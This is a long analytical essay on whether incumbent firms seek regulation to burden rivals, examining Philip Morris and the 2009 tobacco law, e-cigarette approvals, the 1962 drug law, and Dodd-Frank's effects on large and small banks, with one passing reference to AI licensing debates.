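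Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues for Philip Morris, set out a plan in 1996 for dealing with health groups. The company would research the groups closely and build relationships with those it considered moderate. It would also try to reduce the anti-smoking movement's funding and damage its leaders' credibility. Slavitt thought laws against selling cigarettes to minors were the most promising subject for cooperation. Philip Morris could advertise the partnership if a group accepted its offer, or question the group's real agenda if it refused.

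Philip Morris carried out part of this. Consultants compiled a database on tobacco control organizations between 1997 and 1999. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a youth organization, accepted money for an anti-smoking program, though many state and local clubs turned it down under pressure from health groups. The next year the company approached local offices of the heart, lung and cancer charities, with mixed results. There is much less evidence that it reduced anyone's funding.

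Yandle's bootleggers profited from a campaign that the Baptists were running anyway, whereas Philip Morris planned to choose its allies among the health groups and use the partnership against the others. Its later alliance with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids over FDA regulation looks very much like what Slavitt had recommended, and the other health groups protested when an executive described them all as partners. But the documents that mention Project Sunrise by name stop in 2000. Nobody has found a document that connects the plan to the 2003 negotiations, and by then the health groups had good reasons of their own to want a law.

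### The Institute of Medicine's report

In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, how a regulator should assess tobacco products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) examines how the tobacco companies responded. It analyzes about 1,000 industry documents and checks them against 80 files from the institute's parent organization, which included all the known correspondence between the companies and the institute.

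The institute did not allow industry scientists on its 12-member committee. Philip Morris's lawyers telephoned the study director, learned that the committee would probably invite evidence from companies, and compiled reports on each member. The company then wrote to offer its expertise, pointing out that the committee seemed to lack people who knew cigarettes well. The committee invited three manufacturers to give presentations and later sent 12 written questions to four manufacturers. Philip Morris's lawyers and executives reviewed what its scientists would say. The company cited an unpublished study suggesting that low-tar cigarettes reduced the risk of lung cancer, but did not provide a copy when the committee asked for one. A few months before the report appeared, Philip Morris invited nine committee members to apply for research grants. One planned to apply until his university's president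 stopped him.

The report came out in February 2001, and Philip Morris was delighted. Scruggs thought its principles for regulation "track so well with our position". The committee recommended testing in stages, with some studies continuing after a product was on sale, much as the company had proposed. It also said, almost exactly as Philip Morris had asked, that manufacturers should be free to sell new conventional cigarettes without prior approval if they certified that these were no more harmful than similar products.

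Philip Morris did not get everything it wanted. The committee set higher hurdles for early testing than the company had suggested, and it wanted regulators to consider the effect on the whole population as well as on individual smokers. John Slade, a physician, had also obtained the companies' answers to the 12 questions and sent the committee a point-by-point rebuttal. Tan and colleagues do not claim that lobbying caused the outcome, and they accept that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without it.

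The episode shows how an expert body can come to depend on the companies it is writing rules for. Little independent research existed on the new products, and the manufacturers had data. The episode is weaker evidence that one company schemed against the others, because R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson recommended much the same tests as Philip Morris, and Reynolds used its presentation to promote its own new product, Eclipse. A rule that compares new cigarettes with those already on sale suits every established manufacturer.

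### Large banks and Dodd-Frank

During the debates of 2009 and 2010, large banks and their trade associations supported some parts of the reform and fought others. They generally accepted closer monitoring of risks to the financial system and a new procedure for closing large failing firms. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, publicly argued for such a procedure in November 2009, saying that no bank should be too big to fail.

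Banks opposed much of the Dodd-Frank Act, especially the parts that threatened their income. The banking associations campaigned against a separate agency for consumer protection. Large banks also resisted the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading with their own money, and a provision that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of banks with insured deposits. They also opposed the cap on the debit card fees that merchants pay. The cap applies only to banks with at least $10 billion in assets, so it is unlikely that large banks wanted it as a way to burden small ones.

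Community banks helped shift part of the cost of deposit insurance onto their largest competitors. Their main association lobbied for the change in Dodd-Frank that based premiums on a bank's assets minus its equity rather than on its domestic deposits. The largest banks' share of premiums rose because they borrow more money from sources other than depositors.

After the act passed, large banks kept trying to loosen it. Citigroup's lobbyists helped draft a 2013 bill to undo most of the derivatives provision. Congress passed a version in December 2014, after Dimon called lawmakers and urged them to vote for it.

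The idea that big banks wanted Dodd-Frank rests largely on remarks that two bank chiefs made later. In early 2013, analysts who had met Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan reported that he thought the new rules widened the bank's "moat" by making it harder for smaller firms to enter the market. In February 2015, Lloyd Blankfein of Goldman Sachs told an investor conference that regulatory and technological demands had raised barriers to entry to a modern high. Both men were addressing investors, who would rather hear about an advantage than a cost. But in June 2011, Dimon had publicly asked the chairman of the Federal Reserve whether all the new rules were slowing the economic recovery.

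Blankfein had also told a Senate hearing in April 2010, before the act passed, that he was generally supportive of reform and that Wall Street would be its biggest beneficiary. His reason was that financial firms are exposed to one another's failures, which is unrelated to keeping out competitors. The record fits companies that accepted a law they could not stop and later noticed some advantages in it, unlike Philip Morris, which pursued a law for nine years.

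### Drug makers before and after thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill began as an attack on incumbents. Wilkening (2021) writes that his investigation, which opened in December 1959, targeted companies' pricing methods, excessive prices, monopolistic behavior and flaws in the patent system. Kefauver believed that a fairly small group of large manufacturers dominated the market and wanted to lower prices by increasing competition, according to the introduction to the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), an interview with the government lawyer who drafted the administration's version of the bill.

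Ellenbogen recalled that his department had been considering a requirement for proof of effectiveness before Kefauver took up the idea. But Kefauver himself proposed that the federal government license drug manufacturers. He was a senator who distrusted large companies, and he is the best-known advocate of licensing in this history.

Those companies opposed the bill. In June 1962, before news of the thalidomide disaster changed the debate, their trade association sent witnesses to a House committee. The Cry Wolf Project, a collection of business warnings about proposed laws, includes some of the testimony. Theodore Klumpp, a drug company president who had once worked for the FDA, said it should be enough for qualified doctors to find that a drug worked, and that the agency should not be "the arbiter" when experts disagreed. Eugene Beesley, the association's chairman, warned that people could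 die if regulation delayed a lifesaving drug.

Tobbell writes in *Allied Against Reform* that the bill was by then "all but dead". Thalidomide revived it, and both houses passed the final version unanimously that autumn. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law's passage to the national shock over the drug rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective and to print generic names in their advertising. The large companies lost on premarket approval, but Congress had removed most of Kefauver's measures on prices, which threatened their income most directly, and the industry's profits stayed high.

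One of those issues was a proposal to make doctors prescribe a cheaper generic drug whenever one was available. The large manufacturers replied that generic drugs had been evaluated less rigorously and usually came from small firms whose reputation nobody could guarantee. This is the closest the drug companies came in these years to using safety as an argument against smaller competitors, but they used it to block a new rule rather than to obtain one.

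Large drug companies complained about the 1962 law. In July 1963 the medical director of Eli Lilly said that the number of researchers registered to test its drugs had halved in two years, and blamed the paperwork. An executive at Lederle Laboratories said that the cost of adapting to the new rules had forced the company to close many projects. The industry was trying to persuade doctors that government control threatened them both, so these complaints may be exaggerated. They are still some evidence that the large companies did not see the law as a gift.

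The industry had more success in shaping how the law worked in practice. In the summer of 1962 its trade association set up and paid for a Commission on Drug Safety, whose members, including Klumpp, came in roughly equal numbers from companies and universities. After 18 months it recommended that the FDA rely more on outside experts and that a permanent advisory body guide drug policy. Many academic doctors also disliked the new rules and were glad to cooperate. Tobbell argues that this alliance let the companies keep much of their control over drug policy and head off further reform. On this account, any capture happened in how the law was administered after it passed, and did not require the industry to campaign for the law.

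Thirty years later the manufacturers did help change drug regulation. By the late 1980s, reviews of new drugs often took two years or more, partly because the FDA had too few staff. Companies had resisted earlier proposals to charge them for reviews because the money might have replaced public funding. In 1992 they accepted fees in return for a promise that the money would pay for additional reviewers and that the agency would meet deadlines. The first year's fee was $100,000 for an application with clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug yet on the market paid half and could defer payment for a year.

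Incumbents did support this regulatory law, but they were paying for faster reviews, which help a small firm waiting on its only product at least as much as they help a large firm. Critics have worried more about the arrangement's effect on the regulator. *Thank You for Regulating* cites a 2007 Institute of Medicine report, which found that the FDA cared too much about approving drugs quickly and too little about their safety. A law can make an agency more responsive to the whole industry without favoring large companies over small ones.

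### What the papers leave out

Almost all the inside evidence about Philip Morris's pursuit of regulation predates the bill that became law. Most of the papers McDaniel and Malone analyzed came from 2000 and 2001. When they searched the archive, it held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the year of the endorsement. They could not explain why the company accepted terms it had resisted three years earlier.

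The tobacco companies withheld many papers about the Institute of Medicine, including draft presentations, by claiming attorney–client privilege. After the 1998 settlements, executives also knew that their opponents might one day read their memos. A careful company would avoid writing down a plan to hurt competitors, so the lack of one in Philip Morris's files is only weak evidence that none existed.

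Researchers' search terms also affect which documents they find. One of McDaniel and Malone's three starting terms was "societal alignment", the company's name for its effort to meet the public's expectations of a responsible manufacturer. Starting with that term is bound to turn up many documents about reputation, and may miss those about pricing or market share.

Even frank memos are written for an audience, and Philip Morris gave different audiences different reasons to support regulation. Its lobbyists used polls to persuade Republicans that regulation would appeal to suburban women. A newsletter for 130,000 tobacco farmers explained how it would benefit growers, and the case made to directors was about legitimacy. The company may have believed all of these arguments, but its papers don't show which of them it would have acted on alone.

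Philip Morris did not always get what it wanted. In three months of 2001, its field staff and consultants met representatives of 650 organizations and won the support of only 20% of them. The company fought for years against judging reduced-risk products by their effect on the whole population, but the 2009 law judges them that way. Philip Morris may even have misjudged its own interests, as a rival's lobbyist evidently believed.

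## Statute and market records: what the 2009 tobacco law did to competitors

Philip Morris's papers record what it hoped a tobacco law would do. The text of the 2009 law shows what the company got, and sales figures give a rough idea of how much that was worth. Competitors expected the law to be worth a lot to Philip Morris. They called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's best-selling brand, and the physician Alan Blum suggested the name "Marlboro Protection Act" to a Senate committee in 2007, according to *Thank You for Regulating*.

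The nickname reflected Philip Morris's market lead. *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009) put the company's share of the American cigarette market at about 51%, and the share of Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, at about 28%. If a law makes it harder to launch a brand or win over another company's customers, the market leader tends to keep its lead, even if compliance costs every company the same. Reynolds lobbied against the bill, and its spokeswoman made roughly this argument. A spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, replied that the bill would not give any one company an advantage. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that it might, but cared more about shrinking the whole market than about who led it.

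### Old products, similar products and new ones

Congress's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) allows any tobacco product that was on the American market on February 15, 2007 to stay there without premarket review. Lawmakers introduced an earlier version of the bill that day. Any newer product needs an order from the FDA. FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* lists three ways to get one: a full application, a report that the product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, or an exemption for a change in additives.

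This grandfathering helped every established manufacturer, including the small ones, roughly in proportion to its existing sales, so Philip Morris gained the most. It hurt companies with new products. It arguably hurt smokers too, since the exempt products were mostly ordinary cigarettes, while less harmful products that might replace them needed approval.

Substantial equivalence is the easier route for a new cigarette. The manufacturer compares its product with an older one, and the FDA must find that the two have the same characteristics or that the differences raise no new questions of public health. Products launched soon after the cut-off could stay on sale while the agency decided, as long as the manufacturer filed a report by March 2011. A company with dozens of old brands can compare a new cigarette with one of its own. A newcomer may use a competitor's cigarette, but the comparison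 covers materials, ingredients and design, and the competitor has no reason to share those details.

The incumbents have had trouble with this route too. The FDA considers an old product new after any change, even a different antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter, and Altria's subsidiaries complain about this in Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026). The agency took four years to issue its first equivalence orders, for two Newport cigarettes from Lorillard, then the third-largest manufacturer. In 2015 it ordered Reynolds to stop selling four cigarettes that had been on the market provisionally. Philip Morris needed new brands less than its competitors did, which was probably its advantage.

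A full application must include every known study of the product's health risks, a complete list of ingredients and a description of the manufacturing process. The applicant has to show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both people who might start using it and smokers who might switch to it. The FDA can ask for clinical studies. Reynolds's spokeswoman predicted that launching a less harmful product would become "much more difficult, if not impossible". Philip Morris also hoped to sell such products, so it was accepting a barrier to its own plans.

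Congress gave small manufacturers more help with existing products than with new ones. They get at least four extra years to meet manufacturing standards and a slower timetable for testing, and they can buy laboratory services jointly. But the slower timetable does not cover new products, and the section on premarket review has no exemption for small companies.

### Advertising, menthol and fees

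The law also revived the advertising limits in the FDA's 1996 rule. According to Redhead and Burrows, the limits banned billboards within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, brand sponsorship of sports, and branded gifts such as T-shirts. Advertisements in magazines with many young readers had to be plain black text on white. Challengers stood to lose the most, because a company trying to take customers from the leader needs advertising more than the leader does.

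The marketing limits changed less than Reynolds feared. The 1998 settlement with the states had already removed billboards and most branded merchandise. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued over the new law, but Philip Morris did not join them. Federal courts struck down the ban on color and images and upheld most of the rest. The FDA never put the billboard rule into effect.

Congress banned fruit, spice and candy flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) counted the exemption among the law's defects, noting that about 70% of the cigarettes African Americans smoke contain menthol. Philip Morris sold menthol cigarettes, but the exemption most helped Lorillard, which had opposed the law and depended on Newport, the leading menthol brand. The ban mostly hurt foreign companies. Indonesian companies made most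 of the clove cigarettes that Americans smoked, and in 2012 the World Trade Organization ruled that the United States was treating clove cigarettes less favorably than domestic menthol ones. The flavor ban is the law's clearest case of shutting out small competitors while sparing large ones. The FDA kept the power to ban menthol and proposed doing so in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025.

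User fees pay for the FDA's work on tobacco. The law set the total at $85 million for 2009, rising to $712 million a year from 2019. It divides the fees mainly by sales, so Philip Morris pays about half of the cigarette companies' share. The fee comes to less than ten cents a pack. In the model of raising rivals' costs, the largest firm loses money on a fee like this because the price rises by less than the fee.

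### Cigarette sales after 2009

Philip Morris's market share did not grow after the 2009 law, as would be expected if the law had created a Marlboro monopoly. The company kept around half of the market for most of the 2010s and had slipped to about 46% by 2024, as smokers short of money switched to discount brands. Reynolds grew to about a third of the market in 2015 by buying Lorillard.

These figures are stronger evidence against the nickname than against the argument behind it. Reynolds's spokeswoman had predicted that existing trends would continue, and they largely did. But Philip Morris had held about half of the market for years before the law, so the law may have kept its share stable afterwards, or smokers may simply have been loyal to their brands. The law's effect is even harder to identify because the federal cigarette tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in April 2009, two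 months before the law passed, which gave smokers a separate reason to switch to cheaper products.

Stock prices are a weak test here, though they can sometimes show whether investors expect a new law to improve a company's prospects. Investors had plenty of warning, because the House passed the bill by 298 votes to 112 in April and a similar Senate bill had attracted 59 co-sponsors the year before. A jump in Altria's price would also have been ambiguous, because investors might have expected the law to hold back its competitors, or might equally have been relieved that it was milder than they had feared.

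### The 1998 settlement

An earlier deal shifted market share much more, and away from the largest companies. Under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, Philip Morris and three competitors owe the states payments that vary with the number of cigarettes they sell. The companies promptly raised prices by 45 cents a pack. Manufacturers outside the deal owed nothing, so they could undercut the big brands and still make a good profit. The four companies' combined share fell from about 97% before the settlement to about 85% in the mid-2000s.

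The negotiators had foreseen some of this. If the companies lost too much of the market to outsiders, they could reduce their payments to any state that did not enforce a law requiring outsiders to put a similar sum per cigarette into escrow against future legal claims. The states therefore had a financial interest in protecting the largest cigarette makers. At first, a gap in the escrow laws let a company that sold in only a few states recover most of its deposit. States closed the gap over the next few years, and the outsiders stopped gaining market share.

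Small companies that joined the settlement within 90 days owed no payments on sales up to about their previous market share. Companies founded later could not get this exemption.

The settlement is a better example of raising rivals' costs than the 2009 law. At first, the large companies bore a cost that their small competitors escaped, and they lost customers as a result. They recovered their position only when the states extended the cost to everyone else.

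### From cigarettes to e-cigarettes

The premarket rules mattered far more for e-cigarettes, which only reached the American market in 2007. Almost none were on sale by the cut-off date, so grandfathering did not help them.

In 2016 the FDA extended the law to other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. The agency then gave manufacturers more time to apply for products they were already selling, but a federal court overturned the delay in 2019, and the deadline became September 9, 2020. By that day the FDA had received applications for more than 6 million products, according to the HHS inspector general.

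*Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted just over 1,000 applications in 2018 and 2019 and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021. Between 2018 and 2025, the FDA took an average of 507 days to finish a review, though the law allows 180 days for a full application. Almost 132,000 applications were still waiting at the end of 2025.

There were far fewer competitors than applications, because each flavor and nicotine strength counts as a separate product. One company applied for about 4.5 million of them. In 2016 the FDA expected a typical application to cost between $100,000 and $500,000. Even at $100,000 each, 25 million applications would have cost $2.5 trillion, so most applicants must have submitted much thinner ones. GAO notes that poor applications slowed the whole process.

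The cost rises with the number of products, which favors a company that sells huge quantities of a few. A vape shop that mixes 20 flavors in three strengths has 60 products. At $100,000 per product, the shop would need $6 million, though it could reuse some of the research. A large manufacturer could spend the same sum on one device and a handful of refills and sell them nationwide.

The FDA turned down most flavored products because their makers had not shown that the flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes do. Good evidence usually requires a study that follows smokers over time, which few small companies can afford. Two makers of flavored liquids objected that the agency had earlier suggested such studies might not be necessary. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim that the FDA had unfairly changed its position. It sent the case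 back to the lower court to decide whether the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had affected its decision.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out another group of denials on different grounds, because the FDA had adopted its flavor standard without a formal rule and public comment, as LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) explains. Those denials covered more than 1.2 million flavored products, according to Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026). The court sent the applications back to the FDA but did not authorize any of the products.

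The FDA has authorized very few products. In May 2026, Koplow (2026) wrote in *CTP Acting Director Statement* that the agency had acted on applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products in five years. By the FDA's count, it had authorized 45 e-cigarette products by then, and NACS (2026), a trade association for convenience stores, reported three more from Juul in August. Five companies hold all of these authorizations, according to the FDA's May 2026 list, and Fontem, the maker of blu, has none.

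| Company | Owner | Authorized | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJOY | Altria | Tobacco and menthol | Some products in 2022 |
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor | British American Tobacco | Tobacco | Menthol and mixed berry |
| Juul Labs | Independent | Tobacco and menthol | The Juul system in 2022, a decision the FDA later reversed |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | Tobacco | Menthol |
| Glas | Independent | Tobacco, menthol, mango and blueberry | None listed |
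| Fontem | Imperial Brands | None | Several blu products |

Most authorized e-cigarettes come from large manufacturers (AP, 2026). That fits the prediction that premarket approval favors big firms, whatever the FDA intended. Large companies could pay for better studies, though they also received many refusals.

Glas is the exception because it is a small company, according to Reuters' *FDA authorizes first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes in US amid political pressure* (2026). Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, found that Glas's fruit flavors had not met the test that menthol products from Juul and NJOY had passed. In Glas's study, smokers using mango or blueberry did not do significantly better than those using tobacco flavor. The FDA excused Glas from showing a difference because its device checks the user's age before it will work. In this case the agency held a small company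 to a lower standard of evidence than two large ones.

In March 2023 Altria agreed to pay $2.75 billion for NJOY, which already had FDA-authorized products, and promised a further $250 million if the FDA approved one menthol pod in one strength. The FDA approved it the next year, according to the trade site Vaping360. An authorization is worth a lot when few companies have one, and a small company that wins approval may soon belong to a large one. But approval rules had also hurt Altria. In 2018 it paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in Juul, which it valued at $250 million by the time it gave up the stake in 2023. Lawsuits over teenage vaping caused much of the loss, and the FDA's refusal to authorize Juul's products in 2022 added to it.

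### Sellers beyond the FDA's reach

A license is worth less when people can sell without one. In March 2026, GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) reported that more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale, when the FDA had approved 39. Burr (2026), in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, cites an estimate that 86% of American e-cigarettes are illicit. Burr is not a neutral source, since he represented Reynolds's home state in the Senate and sponsored a rival bill in 2009, but GAO's product count also suggests a very large illegal market.

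Many of the unauthorized products come from China. The FDA can seek court orders against American manufacturers and shops, but it has much less power over factories abroad. The 2009 law directed the agency to collect registrations from domestic factories and to write registration rules for foreign ones. According to Helix Innovations, the FDA did not propose the foreign rules until June 2026, and before then it lacked basic information about who was supplying the illicit market.

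In September 2026 two Altria subsidiaries sued the FDA over its rule for full applications. Some of their applications had been waiting for more than six years, while Chinese companies sold products they had never submitted for review. This resembles the theoretical case in which sellers outside a rule's reach leave the large firm worse off. A Reynolds subsidiary asked to join the suit, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

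In their complaint, the Altria companies say they support rigorous premarket review and object only to the delay. The complaint is advocacy, and its requests are partly self-serving, because the companies want the court to throw out the rule for everyone but also to stop the FDA from enforcing premarket review against their own delayed products. Still, companies benefiting from a barrier to entry would have little reason to challenge it in court.

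The FDA has started to loosen its review of new products. In May 2026 it issued guidance that lets companies launch certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before it has fully vetted them. The change followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House, and some of the officials who enforce the rules learned of it the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The guidance covers products with pending applications, and advocacy groups are challenging it in court, the Tobacco Law Blog reports. In September the agency also promised simpler application rules, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

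If industry pressure produced the May guidance, the guidance is a stronger candidate for capture than most of the 2009 law. However, it lowered a barrier to entry, whereas critics of AI licensing usually describe capture that raises one. Companies of any size with a pending application can benefit.

### Smoking since 2009

The 2009 tobacco law could suit Philip Morris and still save lives. Congress found that tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year and that nearly all new users were minors. It estimated that halving tobacco use among minors would save over 3 million of them from early death. The law gave the FDA power to remove harmful ingredients from cigarettes and to reduce nicotine, though not to zero. It also banned words such as "light" and "mild", which had led many smokers to think some cigarettes were safer.

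Glantz and colleagues thought the law had many strengths but called it a missed opportunity. In their view, even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company was the market leader. They complained that health groups had stuck to terms negotiated years earlier, when Republicans were in power. They argued that the groups could have demanded more by 2009, when the president was sympathetic and a court had ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law. They compared the law with the cigarette labeling act of 1965, which introduced weak health warnings and in return stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising for more than four decades.

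Since 2009, the share of adults who smoke has fallen from about 21% to under 12% in 2022, and the share of high school students who smoke from about 17% to under 2% in 2024. The law did not cause all of this decline. Smoking had been falling since the 1960s, cigarette taxes went up, and many teenagers took up vaping instead.

The flavor ban offers a cleaner test because it began on a known date. Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko estimated in 2017 that it made teenagers about 17% less likely to smoke. They also found that more teenagers turned to menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes. The ban seems to have worked, but the menthol exemption probably made it less effective.

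The FDA has made little use of its strongest powers. It did not propose a limit on nicotine in cigarettes until January 2025. Congress required large graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but tobacco companies' lawsuits kept them off for more than 15 years. The long-term health gains that supporters hoped for depended heavily on these measures.

Strict review of e-cigarettes can harm public health as well as protect it. According to R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind*, a 2026 Cochrane review found strong evidence that e-cigarettes help more smokers quit for at least six months than nicotine patches or gum do, though the evidence on long-term harm is less clear. Delays and refusals may therefore have kept some adults smoking, but also kept some flavored products away from teenagers. Both effects are smaller than one would expect from the number of refusals, because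 adults and teenagers could still buy unauthorized e-cigarettes.

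## Cost surveys and size-threshold studies: small banks after Dodd-Frank

There is little evidence that large banks sought the Dodd-Frank Act to burden small ones, so its value as a precedent depends mostly on how it affected small banks' costs. Estimates of the law's overall cost vary enormously. Regulators have generally argued that costs barely rose, while Gary Cohn, then Donald Trump's chief economic adviser, spoke in 2017 of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The evidence that small banks pay more for compliance relative to their size is fairly strong, but it is much harder to show how much of the difference Dodd-Frank caused, or that the law drove small banks out of business.

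### A cost that banks do not record

Banks file accounts with their regulators every quarter, but the accounts have no line for compliance. The nearest figure is noninterest expense, which covers all of a bank's costs except interest, including salaries, buildings, computers and lawyers. If a loan officer spends every Friday checking compliance paperwork, the cost appears only as salary. The accounts do have separate entries for legal, auditing and data-processing costs, but Cyree (2016) points out in *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis‐Based Regulation* that small banks often leave them blank.

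A bank that stops offering mortgages because the rules are too much trouble loses income, but that cost never appears as spending. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* argues that banks similarly cut back on small business loans, because the fixed cost of making a loan is hardest to recover on a small one. The share of small loans in banks' business lending fell by 9 percentage points after 2010, and the decline was twice as large at small banks.

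Researchers therefore ask bankers to estimate the cost, or infer it from changes in total expenses or from what banks do to avoid a rule.

A bank's size here means its assets, mainly the loans and securities it holds. The Federal Reserve counts any bank with less than $10 billion as a community bank, while another federal regulator draws the line at $1 billion. The difference matters for compliance because larger banks have many more employees. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bank with $100 million in assets had about 25 employees in 2014, and one with $10 billion had 1,173. Hiring one compliance officer would add 4% to the first bank's staff and less than 0.1% to the second's.

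### What bankers report

*Scale Matters* (2016), from the St. Louis Fed, has the clearest figures on compliance costs by bank size. It draws on a survey in which state banking regulators asked community banks how much they spent on compliance in 2014. Of the 974 banks that replied, the economists could use 469, all with no more than $10 billion in assets. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of their noninterest expense, while those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%. Staff accounted for more than 60% of the cost at banks of every size. Legal costs were the only category that took about the same share of expenses at small banks as at larger ones.

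These figures suggest that compliance is only partly a fixed cost. The larger banks spent about 11 times as much on it as the smallest, while their total noninterest expenses were roughly 33 times as high. A wholly fixed cost would have been the same for both groups.

The economists used supervisors' confidential ratings of bank management to check whether larger banks spent relatively less because they complied less carefully. Top ratings tended to be more common at larger banks, which gives no sign of less careful compliance, but this is only a partial check because the ratings cover management in general.

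The survey has two bigger limitations. Bankers reported the cost of all regulation, including much older laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks identify new customers and track large deposits, so a single year's figures cannot show how much Dodd-Frank added. The sample also stops at $10 billion in assets, so it compares small banks with medium-sized ones. It excludes JPMorgan Chase, which has to follow many rules that none of the sampled banks face.

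Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, extended the analysis to the annual surveys from 2015 to 2024. Siems is chief economist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, which runs the survey. Between 370 and 606 banks answered the compliance question each year, or about 9% to 12% of American banks. Siems compared the smallest quarter of them with the largest. Siems and Ross, in *Too Small to Scale*, give the share of each type of spending that bankers attributed to compliance over the ten years:

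| Type of spending | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11% to 15.5% | 6% to 10% |
| Data processing | 16.5% to 22% | 10% to 14% |
| Consulting | 50% to 64% | 19% to 30% |
| Legal | 17% to 31% | 14% to 21% |

For accounting and auditing, the gap was between 5 and 17 percentage points. Except in legal costs, the differences were statistically significant every year. The gap in personnel costs matters far more than the large gap in consulting, which was one of the smallest compliance costs in the 2014 figures. The personnel gap was widest in 2019, at 8.2 points, a year after Congress relaxed some of the rules, and narrowest in 2023, at 3.8 points.

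Exaggeration by bankers could explain the gap between small and large banks only if the smallest banks exaggerated more. That is possible, since they have campaigned hardest for relief. The supervisors' association also favors lighter rules for small banks, and Siems and Ross use the results to argue for them, though they accept that the figures show a correlation and cannot prove that compliance made small banks less profitable. The surveys began five years after Dodd-Frank, so they cannot show whether the gap existed before the law. Even the "largest" banks in the surveys are fairly small, because in 2024 that group started at $922 million in assets.

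The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, surveyed about 200 banks in 41 states, each with less than $10 billion in assets. *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?* (Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann, 2014) reports that the median number of compliance staff had risen from one to two, and that more than a quarter of the banks planned to hire another. About a quarter were considering a merger. Bankers worried most about the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and its mortgage rules, and some were considering ending home lending.

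More than 80% of the banks said their compliance costs had risen by over 5% since 2010. That is a low threshold, since consumer prices rose by about 7% in the three years after the act passed. The doubling of compliance staff is better evidence, because bankers can count employees more reliably than they can estimate costs. But the banks with the most complaints about Dodd-Frank may have been more likely to answer the survey, and a bank that considers a merger may not agree to one.

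### What bank accounts show

Banks' financial accounts avoid the problem of exaggeration in surveys but measure compliance costs less directly. *Has Dodd–Frank affected bank expenses?* (Hogan and Burns, 2019) uses data on American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2016. It tests whether noninterest expenses jumped when the act passed or rose with the number of regulations that followed.

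Hogan (2019), in *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act*, estimates that banks' costs rose by $64.5 billion a year, with a range of $58.7 billion to $86.1 billion. Large banks accounted for most of the increase, but costs rose by a greater percentage at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Outside costs, such as lawyers and consultants, rose once, soon after the act passed. Salaries rose gradually as regulators issued the rules. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if banks first paid for advice and later hired staff.

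Other studies of similar accounts found little or no increase in expenses. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2015 that noninterest expenses had fallen or stayed flat since the act passed, and a 2014 Richmond Fed study found only a small increase. Burns explained the difference in a 2019 article for AIER, a free-market research institute. Noninterest expenses had been falling relative to assets since long before the crisis, and Hogan and Burns measured the increase against a continuation of that trend. Suppose a bank's expenses were on course to fall from 3% of assets to 2.7% but stayed at 3%. A simple comparison over time would show no increase, while Hogan and Burns's method would show an increase of 0.3% of assets.

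Their estimate therefore depends on whether expenses would have kept falling. Burns may well be right that banks hid compliance costs by cutting other spending, but banks may also have already made the easiest savings. Total expenses also include much besides compliance. Large banks paid billions of dollars in these years to settle claims over mortgages they had sold before the crisis, and Dodd-Frank did not cause those claims, so Hogan goes too far in describing the whole increase as compliance cost.

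Cyree compared the effects of three laws on bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets, using data from 1991 to 2014. According to Siems's summary, Cyree found little sign of extra burden after a 1991 banking law and a modest increase in costs after the Patriot Act of 2001. After Dodd-Frank, small banks employed more people and spent more on salaries, while profits and loans per employee fell. The comparison with earlier laws makes this better evidence about Dodd-Frank than a single-year survey. Still, Dodd-Frank came just after the worst recession since the Great Depression, and weak demand for loans could have reduced both profits and lending.

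### Banks that stay below the line

Dodd-Frank's main size thresholds were $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. A bank that reached $10 billion faced Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervision, a cap on debit card fees, and mandatory stress tests, which estimate how it would cope with a severe recession. At $50 billion, it faced stricter rules on matters such as liquidity, its ability to raise cash quickly.

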